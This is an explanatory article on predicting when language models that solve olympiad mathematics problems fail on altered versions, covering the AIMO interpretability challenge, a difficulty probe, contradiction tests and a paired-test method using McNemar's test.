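If users could tell when a model that solves a problem would fail on a changed version, they could check its answers to similar problems more carefully. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to develop methods for this. Each entry must predict whether a model that solves an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes.

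The organisers label a model "robust" on a problem if no type of change lowers its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and "spurious" if any type lowers it by at least 25. They leave out the cases in between. All but one type of change, such as rewording the problem, renaming its variables or adding typos, keep the answer the same, and the other makes the problem unsolvable. A "robust" label therefore doesn't show that a model would notice when a small edit calls for a different method.

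Štefánik and colleagues give examples of large drops in success rate. GPT-5.2 went from 100% to 60% on one reworded problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 60% to 30% on another after typos were added. The round figures suggest ten attempts at each version, so Gemini's fall from six successes to three could easily be chance. Qwen3.5's fall from 100% to 10% on an unsolvable version is too large to be easily explained by chance.

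Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, used a "difficulty probe". To measure difficulty, they had a small Qwen model attempt 497 olympiad problems and recorded how much it wrote for each. They then fitted a formula that predicts this length from a model's internal activity as it reads a problem. The probe predicts "robust" when the expected length is short and "spurious" when it is long.

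The probe was right on 28 of 34 labelled cases for four small models. Giving each model one fixed label for every problem got 18 right, and a rule based only on the length of the problem's text got 24, four fewer than the probe. Ishraq and colleagues also chose to link easy problems with robust answers after looking at these 34 cases. The cases aren't independent, since some problems are near-copies of others and models given the same problem always had the same label. On 14 hidden cases, the probe got ten right, one more than the fixed labels.

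The link between difficulty and robustness reversed on 137 labelled MATH problems. The probe rates a randomly chosen robust case as easier than a randomly chosen spurious one 88% of the time on the olympiad problems, but only 35% of the time on MATH, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the labels record different weaknesses. Most spurious labels on MATH came from moving the problem to a new setting, while the most common cause on the olympiad problems was an added contradiction, although the olympiad finding is based on only seven problems.

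Ishraq and colleagues also tested contradictions directly, using 164 altered competition problems. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 responses and gave the original problem's answer in 44%. Its limit was 16,000 tokens, far below the competition's 100,000, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about the leading ones.

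In a separate experiment, the small Qwen model noticed 23% of contradictions in the fifth of problems whose wording was most familiar to it, and 39% in the fifth whose wording was least familiar. This fits the idea that a model checks a problem less carefully when it recognises it. But problem length explains part of the difference, and the rest could be due to chance.

### Averages and paired tests

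A benchmark average depends on the mix of problems in the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 94% of ordinary problems right but only 30% of altered ones, and one question in a hundred is altered. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 94 + 0.01 × 30, or 93.4%. The weakness lowers the average by less than a point, but a user who asks an altered question has a 70% chance of getting a wrong answer. The high average shows that the model knows the usual methods and is probably right on a typical question, but not how it handles a problem that resembles a famous one but has a different condition.

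Failures on altered puzzles do not show that models can only repeat known solutions. Nature reports that the best system in a 2026 test solved six of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. It used ChatGPT, with a panel of three chatbots to check and improve the answers. The same model can fail on altered puzzles and solve new research problems, because a new research problem is less likely to closely resemble a famous one whose solution the model can reuse. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, similarly found that agents that analyse compiled programs recalled some published answers but still solved most tasks after superficial changes.

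Users can measure the risk in their own work with a paired test. For each of several problems that the model already solves, they write a simple perturbation, which the original method still solves, and a hard one, which needs a different method. For example, two pumps that fill a tank in 3 and 6 hours separately take 1/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2 hours together. In the simple version, the pumps take 4 and 12 hours, and the answer is 3. In the hard version, the first pump still fills the tank in 4 hours but the second drains it in 12, so the answer is 1/(1/4 − 1/12) = 6. A model that answers 3 to the hard version has probably used the old method, and one that answers 2 has probably recalled the old answer. The hard version is almost no more difficult mathematically, so a lack of mathematical skill is unlikely to explain either error.

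A second person should solve every altered version without seeing the answer key. The model should then attempt each version several times in separate conversations, with the same settings and any stored procedures it will have in actual use. The set-up can affect the results. When Han and colleagues ran the same model in a different agent program, 40 of their 98 skills switched between helping and hurting.

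The user should compare the pairs in which the model solves one version but not the other. Suppose that, out of 40 pairs, the model solves only the simple version in 12 and only the hard version in three. If the edit made no difference, the model would be equally likely to solve either version in each of these 15 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Štefánik and colleagues plan to use to compare entries. The user should also count how many of the 12 failures give the old method's answer, since the others may be ordinary mistakes. Even if the model never misapplies a method in 40 hard versions, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.
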